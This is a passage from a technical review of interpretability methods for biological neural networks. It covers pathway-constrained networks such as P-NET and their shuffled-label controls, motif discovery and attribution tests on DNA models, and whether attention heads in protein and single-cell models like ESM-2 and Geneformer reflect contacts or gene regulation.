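Some networks have pathways in their design. Their developers assign each hidden unit to a gene, protein or pathway and remove every connection that a biological database doesn't support. For one layer, this means

h = φ((M ∘ W)x + c)

where *x* is the layer's input, *W* contains the weights, *c* contains constants, and φ is a nonlinear function. *M* is a mask with a 1 wherever the database records a link and a 0 elsewhere, and ∘ multiplies the two tables entry by entry. A unit labelled "DNA repair" can then receive input only from genes that the database lists under DNA repair. Its name guarantees where its information comes from but not what it computes. After training, it might respond to the overall activity of the pathway, to one gene in it, or to a mixture with no biological name.

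Fortelny and Bock (2020), in *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, built neural networks, called KPNNs, from recorded interactions between proteins and genes. One predicted whether an experimenter had stimulated a T cell through its receptor. Gene expression fed into units for regulatory proteins, which fed into units for signalling proteins, which fed into a unit for the receptor. The network was about as accurate as ordinary ones, the best of which had 151 times as many connections.

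Hidden units can be unreliable as explanations. In a simulated network, Fortelny and Bock gave two hidden units access to equally informative genes. Across retrainings, the importance of the two units had a correlation of −0.79, because the network could rely on either. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made both consistently important because the network could no longer rely on one alone. Dropout stabilised the explanation by changing what the network learned, so it can help someone designing a new model but can't make an existing model's explanation reliable.

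Units with many connections also tended to receive more importance regardless of the data. A unit connected to 500 genes has more chances to pick up something predictive than one connected to five.

### The P-NET retraining study

P-NET is a well-known pathway network for prostate cancer. It takes mutations and changes in gene copy number as input, passes them through units for 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways, and predicts whether a tumour is primary or metastatic. Its developers trained it on data from 1,013 patients and used DeepLIFT to rank its genes and pathways. The published ranking came from one choice of random seeds.

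For *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) trained 50 copies of the network. The copies had similar accuracy, and many units kept similar importance scores, but others changed considerably. In the fifth and sixth layers, for example, the most important unit in the original network ranked only second in the copies. Scores were much less stable in DTox, a pathway network that predicts whether chemicals are toxic. Correlations between the scores of its copies ranged from 0.98 to −0.98, and a correlation near −1 means that one copy ranks the units in nearly the opposite order to the other.

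Esser-Skala and Fortelny then trained P-NET on two kinds of artificial data to find out how much of its ranking came from the network's structure. In the deterministic control, they gave every gene a mutation and extra copies in all metastatic samples, and neither in primary ones. Every gene then perfectly predicted whether a sample was metastatic, so differences in importance could come only from the structure. Some units still scored much higher than others, consistently across retrainings. The top units in the real ranking scored well above this control, but many lower ones scored at or below it.

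For the other control, they assigned the labels "primary" and "metastatic" to patients at random. The networks' accuracy on new patients was at chance, but their importance scores were still reproducible and about as large as those from the real labels. These scores also correlated more strongly with the real scores (0.48) than the deterministic scores did (0.25).

This is the study's most important result for anyone using retraining as a test. A unit can receive a high score in all 50 copies even when there is nothing to explain. As a rough model, an importance score has three parts:

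scoreᵢ = wiringᵢ + dataᵢ + noiseᵢ

Retraining a network from new random seeds changes only the noise in its ranking of genes and pathways. Averaging over many retrained copies removes most of that noise but doesn't separate the effect of the network's wiring from the effect of the data, so a stable ranking could still mostly reflect the wiring. Shuffling the labels before retraining removes the real relationship between the data and the outcome, which gives an estimate of the wiring's effect.

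Esser-Skala and Fortelny describe one random assignment of labels for the shuffled control. If every copy trained on it, the copies could have agreed partly because they had memorised the same accidental patterns. A new shuffle for each copy would rule this out. But wiring clearly plays a part, since the deterministic control also gave reproducible scores, and importance under shuffled labels was higher for more central units. The best predictors were reachability, the number of units that can send information to a given unit by any route, and betweenness, the number of shortest paths that pass through it. The number of direct connections mattered less. P-NET already adjusts its scores for direct connections, but the bias remained.

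They corrected for it by putting the real and shuffled scores on the same scale, averaging each over all copies and subtracting the shuffled average from the real one. *AR*, the gene for the androgen receptor, kept a strongly positive score, which fits the central role of androgens in prostate cancer. *MDM4*, which P-NET's developers had supported with laboratory experiments, also stayed positive. *TP53* became negative, which means that P-NET gives it at least as much importance when the labels are meaningless, though the gene could still be relevant to metastasis.

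They repeated the analysis on lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancers from another dataset. Before correction, the importance scores for different cancers had correlations of 0.55 to 0.83, which suggests that much of each ranking came from the network rather than the disease. After correction, the correlations ranged from −0.02 to 0.47. Removing bias must explain some of this drop, but subtracting one noisy score from another also lowers correlations, and the cancers may share real mechanisms. A further test would be to split the patients with each cancer into two halves and compare the corrected scores. If the scores agreed well between halves but poorly between cancers, they would be specific to each cancer and not just noisy.

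Few developers had used such controls. Of 25 pathway networks that Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed, one had been tested by repeated training and another, DTox, by comparison with shuffled labels. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (2025), Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues later reviewed 86 papers and found that only 22 compared their model with other networks built on biological knowledge. They describe one newer design, DeepBINN, that ranks pathways over repeated trainings. This accounts for variation between trainings but wouldn't reveal a bias that every trained copy shares.

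### Networks with random pathways

Researchers have also randomised which genes are assigned to each pathway. If a network predicts equally well when its "DNA repair" unit receives random genes, its accuracy doesn't depend on which genes are recorded as members of that pathway.

Studies conflict on whether real biological connections improve P-NET's predictions. Pedersen, Tesileanu and colleagues (2023), in *Reusability report*, trained 30 copies with the real connections and 30 with the same number of randomly permuted connections. The permuted networks did significantly worse on a measure of how precisely they identified metastatic cases. But Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity is All You Need*, compared 15 pathway-based models with randomised versions and found no significant advantage for the real pathways in any of them. The randomised version was significantly better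 in three. P-NET's area under the ROC curve (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.899 with real pathways and between 0.887 and 0.896 with three kinds of randomisation.

The two studies differed in ways that could explain this. Pedersen and colleagues tested every copy on the same 102 patients, so their result might depend on that group, whereas Caranzano and colleagues used 20 different divisions of the data. Pedersen and colleagues also report preserving only the total number of connections when they randomised the network, so their permuted networks may have lost the large hubs of a biological network as well as the real pathway memberships. Caranzano and colleagues kept the number of connections to each unit, which preserves the hubs. Their later comparison therefore seems to be the better test of whether pathway membership matters. It isn't decisive for P-NET, because there were small differences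 in favour of the real pathways and they used a single randomisation of each kind. They repeated the randomisation 30 times for five other models, with similar results.

Pathway networks may work well because they have few connections, which limits overfitting when there are many genes and few patients. When five of these models were trained with different shares of connections removed, the share implied by the pathway database was never significantly better than the best alternative, and in two models it was significantly worse. The comparison favors the alternatives because the best one was picked using the test data, but the result still suggests that developers should tune the number of connections as they would any other setting.

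Networks with randomised pathways can still identify relevant genes. DeepKEGG predicts whether a cancer will return. Of its top 100 features, 21 had known links to tumours when the model used real pathways, and 20 did when it used random ones. In two other models, the importance rankings from real and random wiring had correlations of 0.40 and 0.56. Finding known disease genes is therefore weak evidence that a pathway network has used its pathways, because a gene that predicts the disease can affect the output through almost any unit.

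Comparing a pathway's unit with units built from random genes is a more informative test of a claim about that pathway. A researcher could replace the genes in P-NET's "DNA repair" pathway with an equal number of random genes matched for mutation rate and annotations, leave the rest of the wiring intact, and retrain. Repeating this with many random sets would show how much importance a unit in that position receives regardless of its genes. If the real pathway scores no higher than most of the random sets, its importance comes from its position, and the label "DNA repair" adds nothing to the explanation.

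## Sequence motifs

Researchers can extract a motif from the network's responses to DNA and only then compare it with known binding sites, whereas pathway labels come from curators.

### What a motif is

Proteins called transcription factors regulate genes by binding short stretches of DNA, and each one tolerates some variation in the letters. A position weight matrix describes that variation. To build one, researchers line up many known binding sites and calculate how often each letter occurs in each column. An invented motif with four columns might look like this:

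| Letter | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Information (bits) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row measures how much each column restricts the choice of letter. If *p* is the frequency of letter *b* in column *j*, the column's information content is

Iⱼ = 2 + Σ_b p_bj log₂ p_bj

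where a frequency of 0 adds nothing to the sum. This motif has 5 bits in total, so a random stretch of DNA with equal letter frequencies matches it with probability 2⁻⁵, or 1 in 32. A random sequence of 1,000 letters would contain about 31 matches on one strand. A motif with twelve fully specified columns has 24 bits and would match only about once in 17 million positions.

Researchers score a possible site by adding up log₂(p/0.25) for its letters, where p is each letter's frequency at its position. GAAC scores 2 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 5. A letter with a frequency of 0 would make the score minus infinity, so researchers first add a small amount to every cell of the table.

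A motif summarises many binding sites, each of which is one occurrence at one place in the genome, such as the MYB site that the insertion near *TAL1* creates. A protein domain is a much larger part of a protein that typically folds on its own. A transcription factor uses one of its domains to recognise a motif in DNA. Proteins also contain short amino-acid motifs, which some sparse features match.

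A grammar is a set of rules for combining motifs, which can cover their order, spacing and orientation. The transcription factor REST, for example, recognises two half-motifs that lie either side by side or about 9 to 14 letters apart. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) recovered this rule from a trained network.

### Scoring single letters

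In-silico mutagenesis is the most direct way to find out which letters a prediction depends on. A researcher replaces each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives, runs the network on each altered sequence and records the change in its output.

In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) mutated the inputs to a network that recognises where cells start translating RNA into protein. Each input had 203 letters, including the start codon ATG at a fixed position. They left the start codon alone and made every possible single-letter substitution in the other 200 letters, which produced 717,000 mutants from 1,195 sequences. Only 18,682 of these (2.6%) changed the network's prediction from "start site" to "not a start site", and most of those created a stop codon, which would end the protein early. Mutations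 three letters before the start codon and immediately after it also had large effects, and biologists know both positions to be important for starting translation.

In-silico mutagenesis needs three runs for every letter, so a complete scan of one AlphaGenome input would take about three million runs. Gradients and DeepLIFT are much faster because they score all the letters in one backward pass, but they only approximate the effect of a mutation. Nagai and colleagues explain why gradients are also noisy for DNA. Networks usually receive each letter as four numbers, one of them 1 and the others 0, but a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to those numbers, which cannot occur in a real sequence.

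Ozbulak and colleagues tested seven faster methods on the mutants that had changed the network's prediction. A method succeeded if its highest-scoring letter was in the mutated codon or, for mutations in the sequence around the start codon, anywhere in that sequence. The best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, succeeded for 45.1% of mutants, DeepLIFT for 41.9% and the worst for 7.0%. The best method found 97.9% of new stop codons but only 3.3% of the other mutations after the start codon. The test may account for part of that failure, because a new stop codon is evidence against a start site, whereas a mutation that removes a helpful letter may leave nothing at that position to highlight.

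### Combining letters into motifs

Letter scores explain one sequence at a time. TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, describe in detail, combines scores from thousands of sequences into motifs:

1. Score every letter, for example with DeepLIFT. Also estimate the score that each absent letter would have if it were there.
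2. Add up the scores in a window that slides along each sequence, and keep the windows that stand out from those in shuffled DNA. By default, between 3% and 20% of windows pass. The best windows, with some extra letters on each side, are called seqlets.
3. Compare the seqlets with one another at different alignments and on both strands of the DNA.
4. Group similar seqlets into clusters.
5. Align the seqlets in each cluster, average them and trim the ends that few seqlets cover.
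6. Cluster again, split clusters that contain two different patterns, merge near-duplicates and dissolve clusters with fewer than 30 seqlets.

Scores for letters absent from the sequence help because two imperfect copies of a motif may share few letters even though the network responds to both for the same reason.

The comparison in step 3 uses a measure that limits the influence of single large scores. For two seqlets with scores *u* and *v*, it is

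J(u, v) = Σ min(|uᵢ|, |vᵢ|) · sign(uᵢvᵢ) / Σ max(|uᵢ|, |vᵢ|)

Suppose one seqlet has the scores (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1). A second has the same 4 but zeros everywhere else, and a third has the same scores as the first except for a zero in place of the 4. The ordinary correlation with the first seqlet is 0.98 for the second and 0.87 for the third. J reverses the order, giving 4/11 for the second and 7/11 for the third, which matches the first at six of the seven positions.

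The clustering also depends on a random seed. Shrikumar and colleagues found the results somewhat unstable at first, so one version of the software clusters the seqlets 200 times and treats two seqlets as similar if they often end up together. The minimum cluster size also affects the results, since a motif with only 25 seqlets would be missing from them however strongly the network responds to it.

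### Why single filters were unreliable

A network trained on DNA can split a motif between several convolutional filters, learn the same motif more than once, or recognise part of it in the first layer and the rest later. Nothing in ordinary training makes one filter correspond to one motif. Early on, researchers often read motifs directly from the filters. This seemed reasonable because a first-layer filter is a small table of weights that slides along the DNA, much like a position weight matrix.

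Tseng and colleagues showed how misleading filters can be. They trained an ordinary convolutional network to recognise sequences containing the motif for the transcription factor SPI1, and it reached 88% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 55% on sequences built to strongly activate the network's filters without containing the motif, and to 48% on sequences that contained the motif along with strings that suppressed the filters.

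The alternative model, ARGMINN, has motifs built into its design. Training penalizes two filters when they are active at nearby positions and both give weight to the same letters. The penalty grows with those weights, which pushes each filter towards a motif of its own. Attention layers then learn how the motifs combine, and high attention scores identify particular motifs in the sequence.

Across several datasets, ARGMINN generally missed fewer known motifs and found fewer duplicates than ordinary filters, another interpretable network or TF-MoDISco. Tseng and colleagues counted patterns that matched no relevant known motif as errors, so finding a real but undescribed motif would have counted against a method. ARGMINN was more accurate than ordinary networks on simulated data, where motifs were the only useful signal, but not on laboratory data, where ordinary networks may gain accuracy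 from other signals, such as the overall share of G and C. Adding the penalty to an ordinary network also made its filters readable, so researchers don't have to adopt the whole design.

### Overlap expected by chance

Researchers often check an explanation by measuring how much of a known motif the highest-scoring letters cover. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) criticise genomics research for relying on a single method and a few successful examples. In their benchmark on transcription factor binding, methods often contradicted one another and failed to locate known motifs.

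Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, point out that such overlap scores need a chance level. Suppose a motif has *L* letters and lies well inside a sequence of *N* letters, and a method marks a stretch of *L* letters at random. There are N − L + 1 places for the stretch to start. Adding up its overlap with the motif over all of them gives L² letters, so the average share of the motif that it covers is

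chance = L / (N − L + 1)

For a motif of 12 letters, the recovery expected by chance is 6.3% in a sequence of 200 letters and 1.2% in one of 1,000. A method that recovers 10% of the motif is therefore at about 1.6 times the chance level in the short sequence and about eight times in the long one.

Han and Kim calculated the chance level for 268 transcription factors in sequences of 512 letters. It ranged from 1.2% for motifs of 6 letters to 4.3% for motifs of 21, a 3.6-fold difference unrelated to any network. The true chance level can be higher because researchers often cut out sequences with the binding site near the middle, so a method that always marked the middle would do fairly well. For the transcription factor CTCF, allowing for position raised the chance level from 3.9% to 7.0%.

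They then fine-tuned two genomic language models, HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2, to recognise the binding sites of five factors. They scored the letters with integrated gradients and put recovery on a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect:

| Factor | Raw recovery | Chance level, allowing for position | Corrected recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.555 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.479 |
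| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.314 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.042 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.041 |

According to Han and Kim, the benchmark treated CTCF and MAX as successes, GATA1 as a partial failure and the other two as near-complete failures. They claim that correcting for chance overturns this classification, because GATA1 comes second. But GATA1 was already second in the raw scores, so its new position comes from measuring it again, not from the correction. The preprint is also inconsistent about whether these scores come from the new models or from a published plot. The argument about chance levels doesn't depend on these results, and it matters most when researchers compare motifs or sequences of very different lengths.

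An attribution method that fails to highlight a motif may still be accurate, because the network may be able to solve the task without the motif. The results for TBP and SP1 suggest this explanation. For both factors, simple classifiers that only counted short strings did almost as well as the language models. For TBP, random DNA received a higher average score (0.983) than real binding sites (0.745).

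### Problems with deletion curves

Deletion curves test whether high-scoring letters affect the prediction. Researchers mask the letters from highest score to lowest, usually by replacing them with N for "unknown". A steep fall in the prediction is supposed to show that the scores are faithful.

This assumes that a completely masked sequence gives a low prediction. For CTCF in Han and Kim's experiment, the completely masked sequence scored 0.596, still above the threshold for predicting binding. The score started at 0.676, fell to 0.555 after 32 letters were masked, then rose to 0.767 after 128. Masking must have introduced a signal of its own, since removing evidence for binding shouldn't make binding look more likely. For MAX, the completely masked sequence scored 0.032, so the score could fall as letters were masked. Checking the score of a completely masked sequence takes a single run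 of the network.

Masking also affects models differently. HyenaDNA reads single letters, but DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, and replacing a letter with N breaks up those tokens. On average, 512 letters made 112 tokens before masking and 186 after 50 letters were replaced with N. A fall in DNABERT-2's prediction could therefore come from the new tokens as well as the lost letters. The comparison is fairer when whole tokens are masked in such a model and the number of masked letters is equal across models.

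### Motifs in retrained networks

Networks that predict about equally well can differ in how clearly their importance scores pick out a motif. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues trained 390 networks on artificial DNA with motifs planted at known positions in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics* (2022). They kept the 327 that scored at least 0.97, where 1 is perfect. For each network, they divided the average importance of the planted letters by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely and was unrelated to accuracy. A network can fit the test sequences well while its output changes erratically between them, and importance scores depend on those changes. The networks differed in design and training method as well as in their starting weights, so starting weights alone may cause less variation.

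In real data, nobody knows where all the important motifs are, so Majdandzic and colleagues propose choosing networks by how consistent their explanations are. One of their measures takes the top tenth of positions in each sequence and counts the six-letter strings there. It then compares the frequency *p* of each string *s* with its frequency *q* in all the sequences:

D = Σ_s p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

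*D* is high when the important letters keep forming the same few strings, as they should if the network has learned motifs. In the artificial data, it roughly tracked how clear the explanations were. Among 26 networks that predict how open DNA is, the most accurate did not have the most consistent explanations. *D* can be higher for a network that has learned a few motifs well than for one that has learned many. It also compares different sequences within one network, so a high score doesn't mean that a retrained copy would learn the same motifs.

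Averaging importance scores over several networks is another remedy, but it requires running all of them. Zhou, Rizzo and colleagues, in *Uncertainty-aware genomic deep learning with knowledge distillation* (2026), instead trained a single "student" network to predict the average output of ten networks and how much they disagreed. Students with different starting weights had more similar importance scores than networks with ordinary training, even after the scores for each sequence were put on the same scale. But if all the students learned from the same ten networks, as the description suggests, some of their agreement comes from sharing those networks. Comparing students trained on two separate groups of ten would show how much.

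Large pretrained models can also give inconsistent explanations when only the fine-tuning seed changes. In Han and Kim's experiment, accuracy differed by at most 0.017 between three seeds for any factor, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but corrected motif recovery differed by as much as 0.220. For GATA1, three seeds were too few to show how much recovery could vary. They gave 0.491, 0.482 and 0.487, but two more gave 0.316 and 0.271, with accuracy almost unchanged.

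A motif from TF-MoDISco should be steadier than the letter scores it is built from because it is an average. If the noise in each seqlet were independent, averaging 30 of them would reduce it by a factor of about 5.5. But averaging can't remove an error that a network repeats at every instance of the motif. The five copies of Basenji2 agreed more often about whole motifs than about single-letter changes, and the gap would probably have been wider if Bajwa and colleagues had not chosen mutations that should strongly disrupt binding. However, they tested known motifs, not motifs extracted separately from each copy. The GATA1 results also show that a known motif can be important in one copy at sites where another copy's scores miss it.

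### Inserting motifs into neutral DNA

Attribution methods show only what single letters contribute in a particular sequence, as Koo and Ploenzke, in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks Beyond Attribution Methods*, argue. They propose global importance analysis, which measures the effect of a whole pattern across many sequences. Researchers generate *N* neutral backgrounds, for example by shuffling real DNA, and insert the motif *m* at the same position in each. The average effect on the network's output *f* is

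effect(m) = (1/N) Σₙ [f(xₙ with m) − f(xₙ)]

Inserting the motif into many background sequences averages out accidental matches and other quirks of any one sequence. A positive effect shows that the motif is enough to raise the prediction in these backgrounds. To test whether the prediction for a real sequence depends on the motif, researchers replace the motif with other letters and, as a control, replace a stretch of the same length elsewhere in the sequence.

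The same method can test a grammar. Suppose motifs A and B each raise the prediction by 1 when inserted alone, and together raise it by 4 when they are 10 letters apart but by 2 when they are 50 apart. The interaction is then 2 at the short distance and 0 at the long one. Repeating the test at every distance, with each motif in both orientations, shows which arrangements raise the network's prediction most.

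The background sequences have to be neutral for the network as well as biologically neutral. Han and Kim's model for TBP gave random DNA an average score of 0.983, so inserting TBP's motif into that DNA could hardly raise the prediction, whatever the model had learned. Researchers should therefore report the score of the backgrounds without the motif.

Insertion tests show what causes a model's predictions, and reporter assays can test whether the same causes operate in cells. Large versions of these assays measure thousands of designed sequences at once, so a laboratory could test the same backgrounds with and without the motif. Tseng and colleagues inserted motifs into inactive DNA according to the rules ARGMINN had learned, and ARGMINN predicted that the new sequences would be about as open as naturally open DNA. Predictions from Borzoi and two other models supported this result. Such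 support is weaker evidence than a laboratory measurement because models trained on similar data can share mistakes.

A negative result in a reporter assay doesn't prove that a motif has no function, because some of these assays place the DNA outside the chromosomes, where the motif may lack the surroundings it needs.

### Weak sites, context and distance

Transcription factors also bind weak sites, which match their motif poorly. A search with a position weight matrix will miss these sites if its threshold is strict, but lowering the threshold by one bit can roughly double the number of chance matches.

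Context can matter as much as the match itself. The stop codon TAG ends a protein only if it is a multiple of three letters from the start codon, but a matrix for TAG scores every copy the same. Context matters for transcription factors too. Tseng and colleagues located real binding sites less accurately with a standard matrix scan for ARGMINN's motifs than with ARGMINN's attention scores, although the motifs were the same. A position weight matrix also treats its columns as independent, so it can't represent a letter that matters only when a particular neighbour is present.

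Motifs are least adequate when a distant stretch of DNA controls a gene. Bajwa and colleagues inserted motifs at four distances from the start of each gene, and predictions from the five copies of Basenji2 generally agreed less about the direction of the effect as the distance grew. Distant sequences tend to have smaller effects in cells, and current models underestimate those effects, so the predictions may have agreed less because there was little signal. Even a correct motif at the right site would explain only part of the prediction, because a motif doesn't describe how information from that site reaches the gene.

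## Attention heads

In a transformer, attention heads carry information from a distant stretch of sequence to the position where the model needs it. A head compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* to set the weights wᵢⱼ, then adds this to the residual stream at *i*:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼW

Here vⱼ is the value at position *j*, and *W* is a learned matrix that converts the values into the dimensions of the residual stream.

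For an input of *n* tokens, a head's attention weights form an *n* × *n* table, which a researcher can read from a single run of the model. This table made heads look like ready-made explanations. In a protein model, it links residues to residues, much like a map of which residues touch in the folded protein. In a single-cell model, it links genes to genes, much like a diagram of which genes regulate which.

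But the attention weights are only part of what a head computes. If vⱼW is close to zero, position *i* can give position *j* a weight of 0.9 and still receive almost nothing from it. Later layers may also not use what position *i* receives. A table of weights that resembles known biology is therefore only a reason to test whether the model depends on the head.

### Heads that track contacts in proteins

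The best evidence that attention weights can match biology comes from protein models. In 2021, Bhattacharya and colleagues reported that 6 of the 480 heads in ProtBERT-BFD carried most of the information about which residues touch. Rao and colleagues trained a regression to predict contacts from the attention tables of ESM-1b, a predecessor of ESM-2. The regression used about 102 of the 660 heads, but averaging the ten best heads worked better.

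Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, turned this averaging into a method that needs very little data:

1. Run the model on ten proteins with known structures and record every head's table.
2. Make each table symmetric, then subtract the background level expected from each residue's average weights.
3. Rank the heads by how well their highest-scoring pairs match real contacts.
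4. For a new protein, run the model once and average the tables of the top ten heads.

The score is the share of top-ranked residue pairs that are in contact. Only pairs at least 24 places apart in the chain are ranked, and the number of top-ranked pairs is half the number of residues in the protein. A protein of 200 residues has 15,576 pairs at least that far apart. If 200 of them are in contact, random guessing would score about 1.3%.

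On 29 proteins unlike those in the training data, averaging the ten heads of a 650-million-parameter ESM-2 scored 45.9%, and the best single head scored 39.6%. The Categorical Jacobian, an established alternative, scored 36.9%. It replaces each residue with each of the 19 other amino acids and measures how the model's predictions change elsewhere, which takes about 19 runs per residue. Averaging heads also beat the Categorical Jacobian in four other ESM models and in ProtT5, which has a different design.

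This comparison slightly favours the heads, because Thorstenson used known structures to choose them and the Jacobian uses none. The Jacobian measures how the model's predictions respond to a mutation, whereas a head's weights could track contacts that barely affect those predictions, so finding contacts more accurately doesn't make the heads a better explanation of what the model predicts.

The number of heads that contribute to contact prediction varies between models. In the smallest ESM-2, one head was the best for more than 65% of proteins, and averaging in many others made the predictions worse. In the 650-million-parameter version, no head was the best for even half of the proteins. Two ProGen2 models, which read proteins from left to right, had no clear contact heads. The best head in the larger one scored 19.3% on an older benchmark, compared with 67.8% for ESM-2's best head.

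### Removing the contact heads

In *RumiFold*, Lu, Bau and Jin (2026) tested whether a model depends on its contact heads. They froze the weights of Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose chat model, and trained small additional matrices, called adapters, so that the model could predict a protein's structure from its own activations. ESMC supplied the input for each residue. In a version trained only on structures, 39 of the 1,152 heads closely matched contact maps, and none did with the adapters switched off.

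Setting the four best contact heads to zero lowered the accuracy of the predicted structures from 0.836 to 0.677, where 1 is perfect. Removing four random heads left it at 0.832 on average, and none of the ten random sets brought it below 0.805. In the version that also answers questions in ordinary language, removing the top contact heads lowered accuracy from 0.826 to 0.444. After more training on protein function, accuracy fell only from 0.851 to 0.795, so even a real dependence on a few heads can change considerably with further training.

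Lu and colleagues also removed seven contact heads only while the model answered questions about a structure it had already predicted. Its average error in stating the distance between two residues rose from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms. Removing seven random heads from the same layers made no difference. Without the contact heads, the model could still name the residue at a given position 96% of the time, so these heads aren't simply parts that every answer requires. Replacing the contact heads' output with its average instead of zero gave a similar result.

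But the contact score doesn't identify every head that matters. When Lu and colleagues removed 32 or more heads, removing the lowest-scoring ones did at least as much damage as removing the highest-scoring ones. They also trained their model directly on protein structures, whereas ESM-2 learned only to fill in missing residues, so the experiment doesn't show that ESM-2 relies on its contact heads in the same way.

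### Attention as a map of gene regulation

Researchers have also used attention weights from scGPT and Geneformer to infer which genes regulate which. The most extensive test of this practice is Ihor Kendiukhov's 2026 preprint. Kendiukhov is also the sole author of several other preprints on the internals of single-cell models, so other groups still need to check much of the detailed evidence in this area. *Identifying Biological Priors and Structure in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Pedrocchi, Stark and colleagues, 2024) independently explored ways to interpret attention maps from Geneformer and another model, UCE.

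Kendiukhov's main test used CRISPRi, a technique that silences chosen genes, in the leukaemia cell line K562. For each of 280 silenced genes, he ranked about 2,000 other genes by the attention weights that linked them to it in undisturbed cells. He then checked whether the genes whose expression changed after the silencing ranked near the top. The weights came from layer 13 of Geneformer, which he had chosen in advance using separate data from brain tissue.

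He compared attention with the ordinary correlation between two genes' expression, and with statistics that describe one gene at a time: its average expression, its variance and the share of cells in which the experiment failed to detect it. He repeated the comparison in K562 cells with CRISPRa, which activates genes, and in a line of retinal cells called RPE1. In the table, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

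| Method | K562, silencing | K562, activation | RPE1, silencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.704 | 0.55 | 0.748 |
| Correlation | 0.703 | 0.65 | 0.658 |
| Variance of the responding gene | 0.881 | – | 0.866 |
| All three gene statistics together | 0.895 | – | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention to them | −0.0004 | – | +0.0001 |

The RPE1 attention score comes from layer 15, and the K562 variance score comes from a smaller set of 151 silenced genes, but neither difference is likely to explain such large gaps. Average expression and the detection rate also score higher than attention in K562, at about 0.84 and 0.81.

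Variance does well even though it produces the same ranking whichever gene is silenced, because some genes respond to many different perturbations. Simple averages over perturbed cells did so well against deep learning models for the same reason. A method could therefore score 0.704 by identifying genes that change easily, so the score doesn't show that attention links particular pairs of genes. In RPE1 cells, attention clearly beat correlation, but adding attention to the gene statistics still gained almost nothing.

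Kendiukhov also compared each responding gene with unresponsive genes that had similar statistics. Attention still scored 0.609, but adding it to the gene statistics again did not improve prediction. These results are hard to reconcile, because if the matching had been perfect, the gene statistics would have been useless and attention should have helped. Perhaps the matching was incomplete, or perhaps one regression across all the silenced genes missed information that only helps to rank the responses to each gene separately. Fitting a separate regression for each silenced gene would help to settle this.

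The attention weights contain biological information. In Geneformer's first layer, they best matched known physical interactions between proteins (0.64), and in layer 15 they best matched known pairs of a regulator and its target (0.75), although only 175 such pairs were available. The results point more to properties of single genes than to co-expression, which the preprint's title says attention captures. When Kendiukhov controlled for the correlation between the two genes in a pair, attention kept 97% of its association with known regulation. When he removed what single-gene properties could explain, layer 13's score for the known pairs fell from 0.66 to 0.54.

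He also tried to account for the values by comparing, for each pair of genes, the vectors that a head produces after mixing the values, but the best layer scored only 0.587 at predicting the CRISPRi targets. This comparison measures whether two genes receive similar information, not how much one receives from the other. Multiplying each weight wᵢⱼ by the length of vⱼW would come closer to measuring that amount.

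### From "no effect" to "not used"

Kendiukhov next ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their weights recovered known regulator–target pairs. If these "regulatory" heads drive predictions about perturbations, removing them should lower the score of 0.704. Removing the top 5 or top 10 left the score at 0.704, and removing the top 50 lowered it to 0.701, a drop that could be due to chance. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. He concludes that the regulatory heads do not causally contribute to predicting perturbations.

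That conclusion depends on where he measured the score, which the preprint doesn't specify for these runs. Ablations in layers 14 and 15 left the score exactly unchanged, so he probably read it from the attention weights in layer 13, which later layers can't affect. Removing the feed-forward block of layer 8, which comes before layer 13, lowered the score by 0.005.

A readout from layer 13 would also explain why random heads seemed more important than regulatory ones. Kendiukhov numbers the layers from 0 to 17, so on average 72% of randomly chosen heads lie before layer 13 and can affect its weights. Known regulatory pairs are easiest to recover from late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score.

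Kendiukhov's explanation is redundancy, which could still apply to regulatory heads in earlier layers, where other heads might do the same job. But these experiments provide little evidence for it. Removing 20 random heads had a significant effect, but removing 50 did not. He appears to have drawn only one random set of each size, so the result may depend more on which heads he picked than on how many. A better test would remove groups of similar heads from layers before the readout.

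The outcome is also a poor test of whether Geneformer uses a head. Geneformer learned to predict missing genes, and nothing in its training rewarded attention weights that rank CRISPRi targets. When Kendiukhov made the top regulatory heads spread their attention evenly over all genes, Geneformer's output scores shifted about 23 times as much as when he did this to random heads. He presents this as proof that the interventions worked, but it also suggests that the model uses these heads for the task it learned. But late heads may have larger effects because they are close to the output, so a fairer control would use random heads from the same layers, as Lu and colleagues did.

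A more direct experiment would hide a regulator's known targets and measure how well Geneformer predicts them with and without the regulatory heads. Hiding non-target genes with similar expression would provide a control. If removing the heads worsened only the predictions for the targets, the heads would have a regulatory role in the model, even if their weights are useless for predicting what happens in cells.

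The comparison with single-gene statistics doesn't depend on any of these ablations. It is enough reason not to treat Geneformer's attention weights as a map of gene regulation unless they provide information beyond those statistics.

### When a head is a good unit

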